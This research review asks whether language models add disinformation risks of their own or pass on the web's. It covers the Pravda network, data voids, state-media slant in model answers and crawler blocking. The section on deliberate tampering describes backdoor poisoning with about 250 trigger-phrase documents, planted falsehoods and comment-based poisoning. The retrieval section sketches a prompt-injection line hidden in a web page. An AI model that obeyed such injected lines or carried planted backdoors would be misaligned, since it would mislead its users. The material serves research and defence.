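# Whether language models create distinctive disinformation risks or inherit those of the web

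## The question and the path from a web page to an answer

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting which word is likely to come next. People increasingly ask them questions they once typed into a search engine, and some of the answers repeat disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread on purpose. Researchers disagree about why. Some think language models have weaknesses of their own, so moving from search engines to AI creates a new danger. Others think AI passes on falsehoods that were already on the web and turning up in search results. The cause matters because a developer can repair a flaw in a model, but a shortage of reliable pages about an obscure official will affect every model and search engine until somebody writes those pages.

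A model is the trained network alone, without search or other tools. An assistant is the product people use, which combines a model with instructions, filters and usually web search. ChatGPT is an assistant, and GPT-4o is one of the models it has used.

### How a page gets into a model or an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text, the training corpus (books, magazine articles, pages scraped from the internet), through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well. For example, it learns to expect "years" after "four score and seven". Fine-tuning then uses far less material, such as example conversations,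 to turn the text predictor into something that can answer questions. A claim from the corpus survives, if at all, as a tendency to produce some words rather than others, not as a stored page, and the model has no reliable way to check where the claim came from.

A model's weights contain nothing about events after training. Assistants get around this with retrieval, which means fetching web pages when a user asks a question. As Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, software finds web documents that match the question, appends them to it, and prompts the model to answer from them. A pre-prompt, which is a fixed set of instructions about how the model should behave, comes before the question and documents. The company that sells an assistant may not have trained the model, so two assistants built on the same model can search different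 sources under different instructions.

Training and retrieval both depend on a crawler, a program that fetches web pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), points to two files that sites can use to help or hinder crawlers. The robots.txt file indicates which parts of a site crawlers may visit, though a crawler can ignore it. The sitemap lists the site's pages, which makes it easy to collect them all quickly. A search engine stores the fetched pages in an index, the set of pages it can return. When a query arrives, the engine picks out the matching pages and ranks them, so a page at position 300 is in the index but hardly anyone will see it.

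Suppose somebody publishes a false story that the fictional town of Orlesk has sold its ambulances to a foreign army.

The story can reach a reader through the training corpus. A crawler fetches the page for a public archive such as Common Crawl, which releases roughly 2 billion pieces of content each month and feeds many training pipelines. The model's developer then removes duplicates, filters the rest and scores it for quality. DFRLab cautions that a page in Common Crawl need not end up in any particular model. If the Orlesk page survives, it is a few hundred words in a vast corpus, and a single copy may have no detectable effect on the model. But if the story appeared often enough, the model may repeat the ambulance story as fact, without a source page, when a reader asks about Orlesk many months later.

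Retrieval is quicker than training. A search engine's crawler adds the page to the index. When a reader asks whether Orlesk sold its ambulances, the assistant turns the question into one or more search queries, and the engine returns a ranked list of pages. The assistant passes a few of the top pages to the model, which writes an answer. The model may refute the story, attribute it to the site, or repeat it in the assistant's own voice without naming the source, which is called laundering. The page might also contain a line meant only for the model, telling it to present the story as confirmed. If the model treats that line as an instruction, the prompt injection has succeeded. Once somebody has identified the site, the assistant's provider can block it from retrieval, which is much easier than removing a claim from the model's weights.

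### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

The best-known attempt to send large numbers of articles through these routes is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material and write none of their own. By November 2026 it had published more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), a post for CheckFirst, which monitors the network. VIGINUM, the French government's service for countering information operations, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The Council of the EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

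The term "large language model (LLM) grooming" comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (26 February 2025). It means publishing material in bulk so that models learn it or assistants retrieve it. The project's researchers saw that the network's sites had no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling, and inferred that the likely audience was automated. The inference is reasonable but indirect, and the researchers also suggested two other motives: saturating the web, and making claims more believable by repeating them in several places. Some people have certainly encountered the material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, which also give the material an indirect route into any training corpus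 that includes Wikipedia. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, quotes the propagandist John Mark Dougan telling a Moscow roundtable that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", which is evidence of his intent but not that the method works.

### The two positions

One argument that models add weaknesses of their own is that they are unpredictable. Rescorla explains that ordinary software follows rules its programmers wrote, whereas nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on a new input, even one very close to its training examples. Many models also give different answers to the same question at different times. An attacker can search for inputs that produce bad answers.

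Other parts of this case concern the form of the answer. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, observe that the model, rather than the reader, now judges whether a search result is relevant and trustworthy. They compare this to a game of telephone, because small errors are introduced between page and answer, and few readers are likely to click through and catch them. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, adds that outsiders can't see a false answer in a private conversation, whereas they can flag a social media post and count its shares. These are real differences from web search, but they come mostly from the product. Displaying the sources prominently would change them without any change to the model.

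*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four assistants, gives the fullest statement of *the web-gap position*. A data void is a topic on which few or no reliable pages exist, so an assistant that searches for it often uses bad sources. The researchers argue that a user sees a planted claim only when a highly specific question, a poorly covered topic, and a failure of the assistant's safeguards coincide. In their audit, the assistants cited Pravda sites almost entirely in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers had reasoned that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions, so they took this pattern as evidence against grooming. That inference is open to doubt, because a sensible propagandist would target topics that nobody else covers. The paper acknowledges that somebody may create a void artificially.

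The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Sadeghi agrees that the trouble arises mainly where credible coverage is thin, and that assistants do well on heavily reported events. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) says that the void creates a vulnerability for language models "just as it has always done for search engines", but that the risk grows when the answer gives no context for the claim. The camps still dispute how a model behaves once it has retrieved a bad page, and whether its readers end up worse off than people who see the same page in a list of links.

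### Three tests for locating a weakness

One test is to change the model and keep everything else fixed, including the web and the index, for example by giving several models the same question and the same set of retrieved pages. If the false answer disappears or changes, there is a model-specific vulnerability. Comparing ChatGPT with Microsoft's Copilot does not isolate the effect of the model, because the search, instructions and filters may also differ.

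A researcher can also keep the model fixed and change the page's visibility by removing it from the index, lowering its rank, or adding reliable pages that compete with it. If the answer changes with the page's visibility, the weakness is at the system level, in crawling, indexing, ranking or the supply of reliable pages. If the answer still mentions the Orlesk ambulances after every page about them is gone, the claim is probably stored in the model's weights.

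Both tests can be positive for the same answer. A more careful model might reject the Orlesk story, and any model might omit it if the page were missing. The failure requires both a bad page and a model that accepts it, so neither is the sole cause. It is more useful to ask how much changing each one would reduce the harm.

The remaining test replaces the assistant's answer with a ranked list of links and compares what readers come to believe. The reason for it is marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea for the misuse of models whose weights anyone can download, and named web search as one of the baselines. Their example is biological: a model can produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet, and an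 analyst who ignores this will overstate what the model contributes. They ask for six things in any assessment:

1. a description of the threat and who is behind it
2. the risk that exists without the technology
3. the defences that exist without it
4. evidence of added risk
5. how easily new defences could meet that added risk
6. the uncertainties and assumptions

They applied this framework to seven published risk analyses and found six incomplete, including the one on disinformation. They concede that the framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also deals with people who misuse a model deliberately, whereas the reader asking about Orlesk is asking in good faith and the deceiver is the publisher of the page. The comparison still applies, and Mitra and colleagues make it directly, arguing that language models in search should be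 judged against existing web search.

### The retrieval route as a chain of probabilities

For a reader who asks a given question, the chance that a planted page ends in a false belief is a product:

P(harm) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(used | retrieved) × P(no warning | used) × P(believed | no warning)

The bar means "given that", and each factor assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The formula leaves out people who read a warning and believe the claim anyway.

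| Factor | What has to happen | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed | The search engine fetches the page and stores it | The web: the site's design, the crawler, the engine's rules |
| Retrieved | The page ranks high enough to reach the model | The web, through ranking and rival pages; the product, through its queries and block lists |
| Used | The claim goes from the page into the answer | Mainly the model |
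| No warning | The answer does not mark the claim as false or doubtful | The model, with the product's instructions and filters |
| Believed | The reader accepts the claim | The reader, and the product's tone and display of sources |

If the probabilities in the chain were, to invent some numbers, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, their product would be 0.0054, or about 5 readers harmed in 1,000. In a data void the page has few rivals, so its chance of retrieval might rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The harm would then rise ninefold, to about 49 readers in 1,000, without any change to the model. A better model that used the claim half as often would halve either figure.

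Volume affects the early factors. The American Sunlight Project sampled ten of the 97 Pravda sites it had counted at the time, for 48 hours each, and found an average of 213 articles per site. It extrapolated to more than 3.6 million articles a year across the network, which is probably too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. If each copy of the Orlesk story had a 2% chance of entering the index, independently of the others, 97 copies would give an 86% chance that at least one got in. Real copies are less independent, because most of the network's sites in early 2025 were subdomains of news-pravda.com, and a search engine that dropped that domain would lose nearly all of them together.

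The same arithmetic gives the marginal risk. With the numbers above, the three factors after retrieval multiply to 0.06. Suppose the reader instead sees a list of links from the same index, one reader in five opens the false page, and three in ten of those believe it. This also gives 0.06, so the assistant's marginal risk is zero, however bad its answers look on their own. If the assistant's figure were 0.12, a data void would multiply the gap between assistant and links by nine. On this simple account, the size of the harm depends on the web, and whether the assistant is better or worse than a search page depends on the model and the product. This assumes that both retrieve the same pages, which may not hold because an assistant often writes search queries that a person would not.

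Few published figures isolate any single factor, because most audits test assistants. The auditor types questions into a product and scores the answers, so one score combines the effects of retrieval, use and warning. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* deliberately used ordinary web interfaces to see what users see. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 responses from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and traced the differences in exposure to hostile-state sources mainly to retrieval practices. Sadeghi describes testing "the leading AI models", but many of the chatbots cited web pages in their answers. DFRLab instead tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model, with no search attached. It gave the model the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether it could complete the rest, which tests only the training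 route.

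## What the crawled web puts into a model's training data

The web text in a model's pre-training data is text that a crawler could reach, and governments publish a great deal of text. The fullest evidence of how this affects models comes from *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) that combines six studies. Five of them deal with China, where the researchers could trace the government's part in the news unusually well. The central authorities write articles and direct newspapers to print them, and earlier work by members of the team had identified 530,694 articles produced this way. The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries officially approved content, and they call the combined collection state-coordinated media.

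### Official wording in a public corpus

Companies such as OpenAI keep their training corpora secret, so the first study examined a public one, CulturaX, which holds 6.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in many languages. Its makers took the text from Common Crawl's archive, cleaned it and removed duplicates. Nearly 190 million of its documents are in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues broke these documents into overlapping five-word sequences and compared them with the sequences in state-coordinated articles. They counted a match when cosine similarity, a standard measure of overlap, reached 0.2. Two documents of equal length reach this threshold when they share roughly a fifth of their sequences. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from one another or from a common source, and the other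 judged that 95% did.

By this measure, 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For documents about soccer and the weather, the rate was near the average.

The paper reports about 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but the two were counted differently. The 3.1 million matches are pages anywhere on the web that share text with state media, while the Wikipedia count covers only pages on Wikipedia's own domain. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, using a similar number of articles, 0.13% of the corpus matched. On that fairer comparison, state media text is still about 12 times as common.

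Only 12% of the matching pages were on domains the researchers could identify as Chinese government or news sites. The ten domains with the most matches include a machine manufacturer, a biotech company and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages contain passages of official wording among other material, rather than full reprints. The researchers think this is most likely because standard phrases spread from site to site across the Chinese internet. A developer who dropped every known government and news domain would therefore keep about seven in eight of the matching pages, assuming the list of domains is reasonably complete. The Pravda network is much easier to filter out, since most of its sites in early 2025 shared one domain.

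A match does not mean that the passage is false. An accurate report of a party congress can follow a script too.

### Traces in commercial models

A public corpus shows only what a developer could have used, so the second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on the same text. The test relied on models sometimes being able to recite their training data. The researchers selected about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the continuation into the real ending meant changing less than 40% of the characters.

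The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. Perhaps official slogans are simply easy to guess. The researchers checked by looking up how each ten-word opening continued elsewhere in the corpus. For 44% of the ordinary openings they found only one continuation, against 6% of the state openings, so the state phrases were actually harder to guess. (Many of the ordinary phrases in the paper's examples are copyright notices and disclaimers, which rarely vary.)

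This is good evidence that the official wording was in the models' training data, but weaker evidence about what the models learned from it. A model could learn a slogan from a critical article that quoted it, and completing a slogan on request is different from endorsing it in an answer.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study carries most of the causal argument, because it is the only one in which the researchers changed the training text and observed the result. They took Llama 2 13b, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download and which had seen very little Chinese. They then continued its pre-training separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

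- scripted news articles
- non-scripted articles from the same group of state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- web pages from CulturaX of similar length, leaving out any that overlapped with state-coordinated media

Every version then received the same fine-tuning, mostly in English, and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama model that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the extra pre-training had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the new version's answer about half the time. It chose that answer almost 80% of the time when the extra pre-training consisted of 6,400 examples of scripted news. Those examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens in total, since each had no more than 512.

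One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was. The version trained on non-scripted news denied it and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news denied it and called China a democracy.

Comparing scripted with non-scripted news helps separate the effect of state scripting from that of Chinese writers' own views. Even without state influence, people who write in Chinese may view China more warmly than people who write in English, and a model would pick this up from any Chinese text. The experiment partly supports this explanation, because all three sets of documents made the model's answers more favourable. But scripted news had the strongest effect, followed by non-scripted news and then web pages. Writers' own views do not easily explain why scripted articles moved the model more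 than other articles from similar newspapers on similar subjects.

However, the two kinds of news were matched only roughly, using topic categories as broad as "business and finance", so the scripted articles may still have covered more flattering subjects. The state also influences the non-scripted articles, and censorship affects what stays on the Chinese web, so none of the three sets represents Chinese writing free of government influence. The experiment isolates the effect of scripting but does not measure the total effect of media control.

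The size of the effect in a commercial model is also hard to estimate. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and here the scripted news came last before fine-tuning, in a model trained on little other Chinese text that could dilute it. The researchers found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The effect shrank when they translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, so a developer's later training can probably offset some of what a model learns from its corpus.

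### Asking in Chinese and in English

The scripted news changed Llama's answers most when the question was in Chinese. If commercial models have learned from similar text, they should also describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and the fourth study tested this prediction.

Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. The researchers had translated each pair of answers into one language, so the assistants could not tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

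The team then used models as judges for a larger set of 828 questions about six countries. On questions about China, the answer to the Chinese version was judged more favorable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's more capable model had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States.

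The fifth study repeated the exercise with questions from real people. It used 822 Chinese-language messages to ChatGPT from the public WildChat collection and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, and the result was the same. The team estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language WildChat conversations opened with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such requests, 29 sought information or an opinion, while 46 asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay. A slant can therefore reach other readers through documents that carry the user's name.

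The percentages measure how often one answer is more favourable than the other, not by how much, so a slight but consistent difference in tone could produce 88%. A favourable answer is also not necessarily false. Whether Xi Jinping is a good leader is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether Orlesk sold its ambulances. The audits establish a political slant, which overlaps with disinformation but is broader and vaguer.

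### Thirty-seven other countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern beyond China. It covered 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so each country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government and institutions. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

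This result is a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ in other ways. Some of their languages have little text online, and developers have probably put less work into how a model answers in Turkmen than in Swedish. But the researchers ruled out some other explanations. When they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, favourability no longer rose as press freedom fell, so the pattern was not merely a result of models being more polite in some languages. The pattern also held with other measures of media freedom and, with one exception, when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

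Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. This is convincing for China, where the evidence covers the corpus, the models' memory of it and an experiment on its effects. For the other 37 countries, they observed only the apparent effects on models. The explanation is plausible there too, but nobody has traced Turkmen state media, for example, through a corpus into a model.

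### The rerun on newer models

By the time the paper came out in May 2026, companies had retired most of the models in it. The team therefore repeated the audits and published the results on a companion website. Its *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models did the judging this time, so the result depends less on any one judge's bias.

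The comparison between countries also held up. Messing, one of the paper's authors, gives a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China. That is very strong, as −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. A change in method complicates the result slightly, because the rerun left out questions that a model refused to answer. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

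Messing also found that newer models recite state phrases at much higher rates than the older ones. Larger models tend to memorise more, but the test also changed. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older models. The scoring accepted a match anywhere in the output, so longer outputs had more chances to match, which may account for some of the increase.

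*Cross-Model Audit*, which also compares models within each language, ranks the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most pro-China model in both Chinese and English. The model looks almost balanced in the rerun because its English answers about China were already strongly favourable, so its Chinese answers won only 59% of comparisons with them. Its difference from other models may come more from its developer, and from the government that regulates the developer, than from the crawled web.

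### Which sites let AI crawlers in

Waight and colleagues suggest that state media are well represented in training corpora partly because they do not need readers' money and so often leave their articles free to read. Many independent publishers need to protect their articles, and since 2023 a growing number have used robots.txt to ask AI crawlers not to collect them.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. They took both sets of sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources, and looked for rules about 63 AI crawlers and similar programs. The table gives their main results for about May 2025. GPTBot belongs to OpenAI, CCBot to Common Crawl and ClaudeBot to Anthropic.

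| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Working sites in the sample | 3,299 | 672 |
| Have a valid robots.txt file | 96.4% | 73.8% |
| Of those, fully disallow at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Disallow GPTBot | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| Disallow CCBot | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Refuse requests from ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |

The gap had widened quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 4.6% of the misinformation sites. Popularity does not seem to explain the difference. The two groups behaved alike among the 10,000 or so most visited sites but diverged further down the ranking.

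Besides posting a robots.txt file, a site can refuse to send its pages to a crawler. The last row of the table shows how often sites did this when the researchers requested their home pages under the name of an AI crawler. Misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot about as often as reputable sites did, although very few misinformation sites mentioned it in their robots.txt files. Under a second Anthropic crawler name, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused the request. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest, though probably still more open than reputable sites overall.

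If a hypothetical 100 sites of equal size, 95 reputable and 5 not, disallowed CCBot at the rates in the table and Common Crawl complied, about 49 reputable sites and nearly 5 misinformation sites would remain. The misinformation share would rise from 5% to 9%. The real change is uncertain. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check which sites ended up in any corpus or whether crawlers obeyed the rules, although they cite earlier work which found that the major crawlers generally do. A new rule also does not by itself remove pages that Common Crawl has already collected, and blocking makes no difference on topics that no reputable site has covered.

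*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) did not repeat the comparison, but it found that roughly 75% of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Fewer than 60% of the top 500 news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with fewer than 10% of top retailers, which fits the idea that sites block crawlers when their text is what they sell. Propagandists want their text to spread, so they don't have this reason to block crawlers.

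*terms.txt* (2026) reports that publishers who want to keep out commercial AI companies often block archives and researchers as well. GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often disallow by name and the one they most often explicitly allow. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of startup websites from November, cites Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues for the contrast between reputable and misinformation sites. It also describes a new line that Cloudflare is adding to the robots.txt files it manages for many customers, which lets a site state separate preferences for search, AI answers and training. If crawlers respect it, a newspaper could stay visible to assistants that search the web while keeping its articles out of training corpora, though this would not improve the balance of those corpora.

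Blocking cannot explain the Chinese results in CulturaX, because the newest part of that corpus dates from January 2023, before many publishers began to block AI crawlers. State-coordinated text was already plentiful. If blocking has an effect, it will be in newer corpora, where it would add to the existing imbalance.

### A weakness of the web, stored in the model

Replacing one model with another changes the strength of the slant. In the original audits, DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions. But the gap between Chinese and English appeared in every commercial model the team audited for it, old or new, as one would expect if the cause is text that all the developers collect. In that sense the weakness is at the system level, because a government shapes what its press publishes, other sites copy the wording, and crawlers gather the copies.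 This can happen without anyone intending to influence AI. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, the team reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models in the past, though it expects them to try.

Waight and colleagues questioned the models without search, so the slant came from the weights, and blocking a site from retrieval would not remove it. Readers also can't see the source of the slant in a model's answer, whereas someone who finds an article from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in a list of links can at least see the name. "Large language models separate the message from the messenger," says Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the paper, in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

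Training can also carry a slant from one language into another. When researchers trained Llama on scripted news in Chinese, its answers became more favourable to China in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, in Korean, probably because these languages share some written characters, and therefore tokens, with Chinese. Search engines have no obvious equivalent, since a search in Japanese mostly returns pages in Japanese, whatever Chinese newspapers have printed. This part of the harm comes from how language models work, even though the training text is from the web.

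None of this shows that one invented story can get into a model in the same way. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a great deal of material, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health communication, not just propaganda, influences models. A single page about Orlesk's ambulances lacks both volume and repetition. The Pravda network publishes enough material, and it may come close to meeting the other conditions in some of the smaller of its 47 languages. Someone who designs text specifically to change a model may need far less of it.

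## Deliberate tampering with a model

Training-data poisoning means planting documents in a training corpus to change the model's later behavior. Researchers used to measure the planted text as a percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%. This implied that larger models were harder to poison, because even a tiny percentage of their training data is a huge amount of text. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere published experiments in which the percentage had little effect on whether poisoning worked.

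### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million weights with a standard corpus of 12 billion tokens to 13 billion weights with 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus to try to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

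A hundred poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size tested, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The table shows how many documents of that length an attacker would need if success depended on poisoning a constant share of the corpus. Its last row is hypothetical, since the experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens.

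| Training corpus | At a constant 0.1% | At a constant 0.0035% | If the number is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 5,400 | 250 |
| 12 trillion tokens | 7.1 million | 250,000 | 250 |

A larger corpus dilutes the poisoned examples, but larger models learn more from each example, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. It also appeared in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

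An attacker may gain less in practice than the table suggests. Anthropic notes in its own account of the work that attackers' main difficulty was already getting any of their pages into a corpus. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

The experiment induced a malfunction, which is very different from a political falsehood, and it relied on a trigger phrase that readers who ask about Orlesk do not type. Hardly any other text showed the model what should follow the trigger, whereas thousands of accurate texts compete with a false story about a famous politician. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive a developer's usual fine-tuning, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching one. So 250 is not an estimate of how many pages would make ChatGPT repeat a lie. The number might be low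 for a subject that nobody else has written about, such as Orlesk's ambulances, but this experiment did not measure it.

### Planting a claim

Alber and colleagues came closer to disinformation in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, because they planted medical falsehoods. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the tampering. The share of misinformation was about six times that of the 250 documents in Souly's largest corpus, and the outcome was harmful medical text in general, which is easier to produce than one chosen claim.

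Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied both whether planted text reaches a corpus and what it does there. Their imagined attacker posts comments on other people's websites. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced those comments with planted text in saved copies of the pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for Dolma 3, a public training corpus. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

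0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, 250 successes would take about 190,000 attempts. But most of the failures occur on pages without comments, and an attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300. Real sites would block some of the posts as spam, but the researchers could not measure how many because they posted nothing on live sites.

To find out what such comments do, the team trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text praising one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, with no trigger. When planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. After fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples, the difference fell from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Larger models generally kept less of the effect.

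Even 0.001% of that model's corpus was roughly half a million tokens, or some 10,000 short comments, many of them repeats. That is slightly more planted text than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to create a working backdoor, yet it barely changed the fine-tuned model. However, opinions may get through some defences better than gibberish does. Developers sometimes have a model rewrite web pages before training on them, and when Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

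Much heavier doses of false text can make a model repeat a falsehood that has circulated online. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts and then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The model said that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson.

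Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed more than half of them. The wording of the passages mattered more than the figure. In a follow-up, passages containing the phrase "arrests for arson" produced the false story in 58.3% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct count of 24. But the planted passages in the main experiment made up 1.76% of a short round of extra training, which nobody could arrange by posting on Facebook. That share was about 11,000 times the share in Souly's largest model.

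A model can also repeat a falsehood when asked directly without relying on it much in other answers. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". On direct questions, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. They then inferred each country's capital from the models' yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. This method produced the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

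Someone who controls a model's training can go further by training it on invented documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025. The model generally held to plausible claims like this one, both when the researchers told it that it had learned something false and when a second model argued against the claim over four turns. It gave up blatant falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity, more easily. The method could be useful to propagandists because most propaganda is plausible, but few of them can run a developer's fine-tuning.

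### Has the Pravda network changed a deployed model?

Nobody appears to have shown that Pravda pages changed the weights of a model in public use. DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl and reports "further signs of LLM ingestion". Some models have therefore quite plausibly trained on the material, but a model can train on an article without later asserting its claims. Proof would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the Pravda pages and one without, and only the developer of a commercial model can make both. An outsider could continue training an open model on Pravda articles, as Waight and colleagues did with scripted Chinese news. That would show how the articles can affect a model's answers, but not whether they have affected ChatGPT's.

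Some developers have taken precautions without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded the Pravda domains and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data, and filtered Russian-language text by topic.

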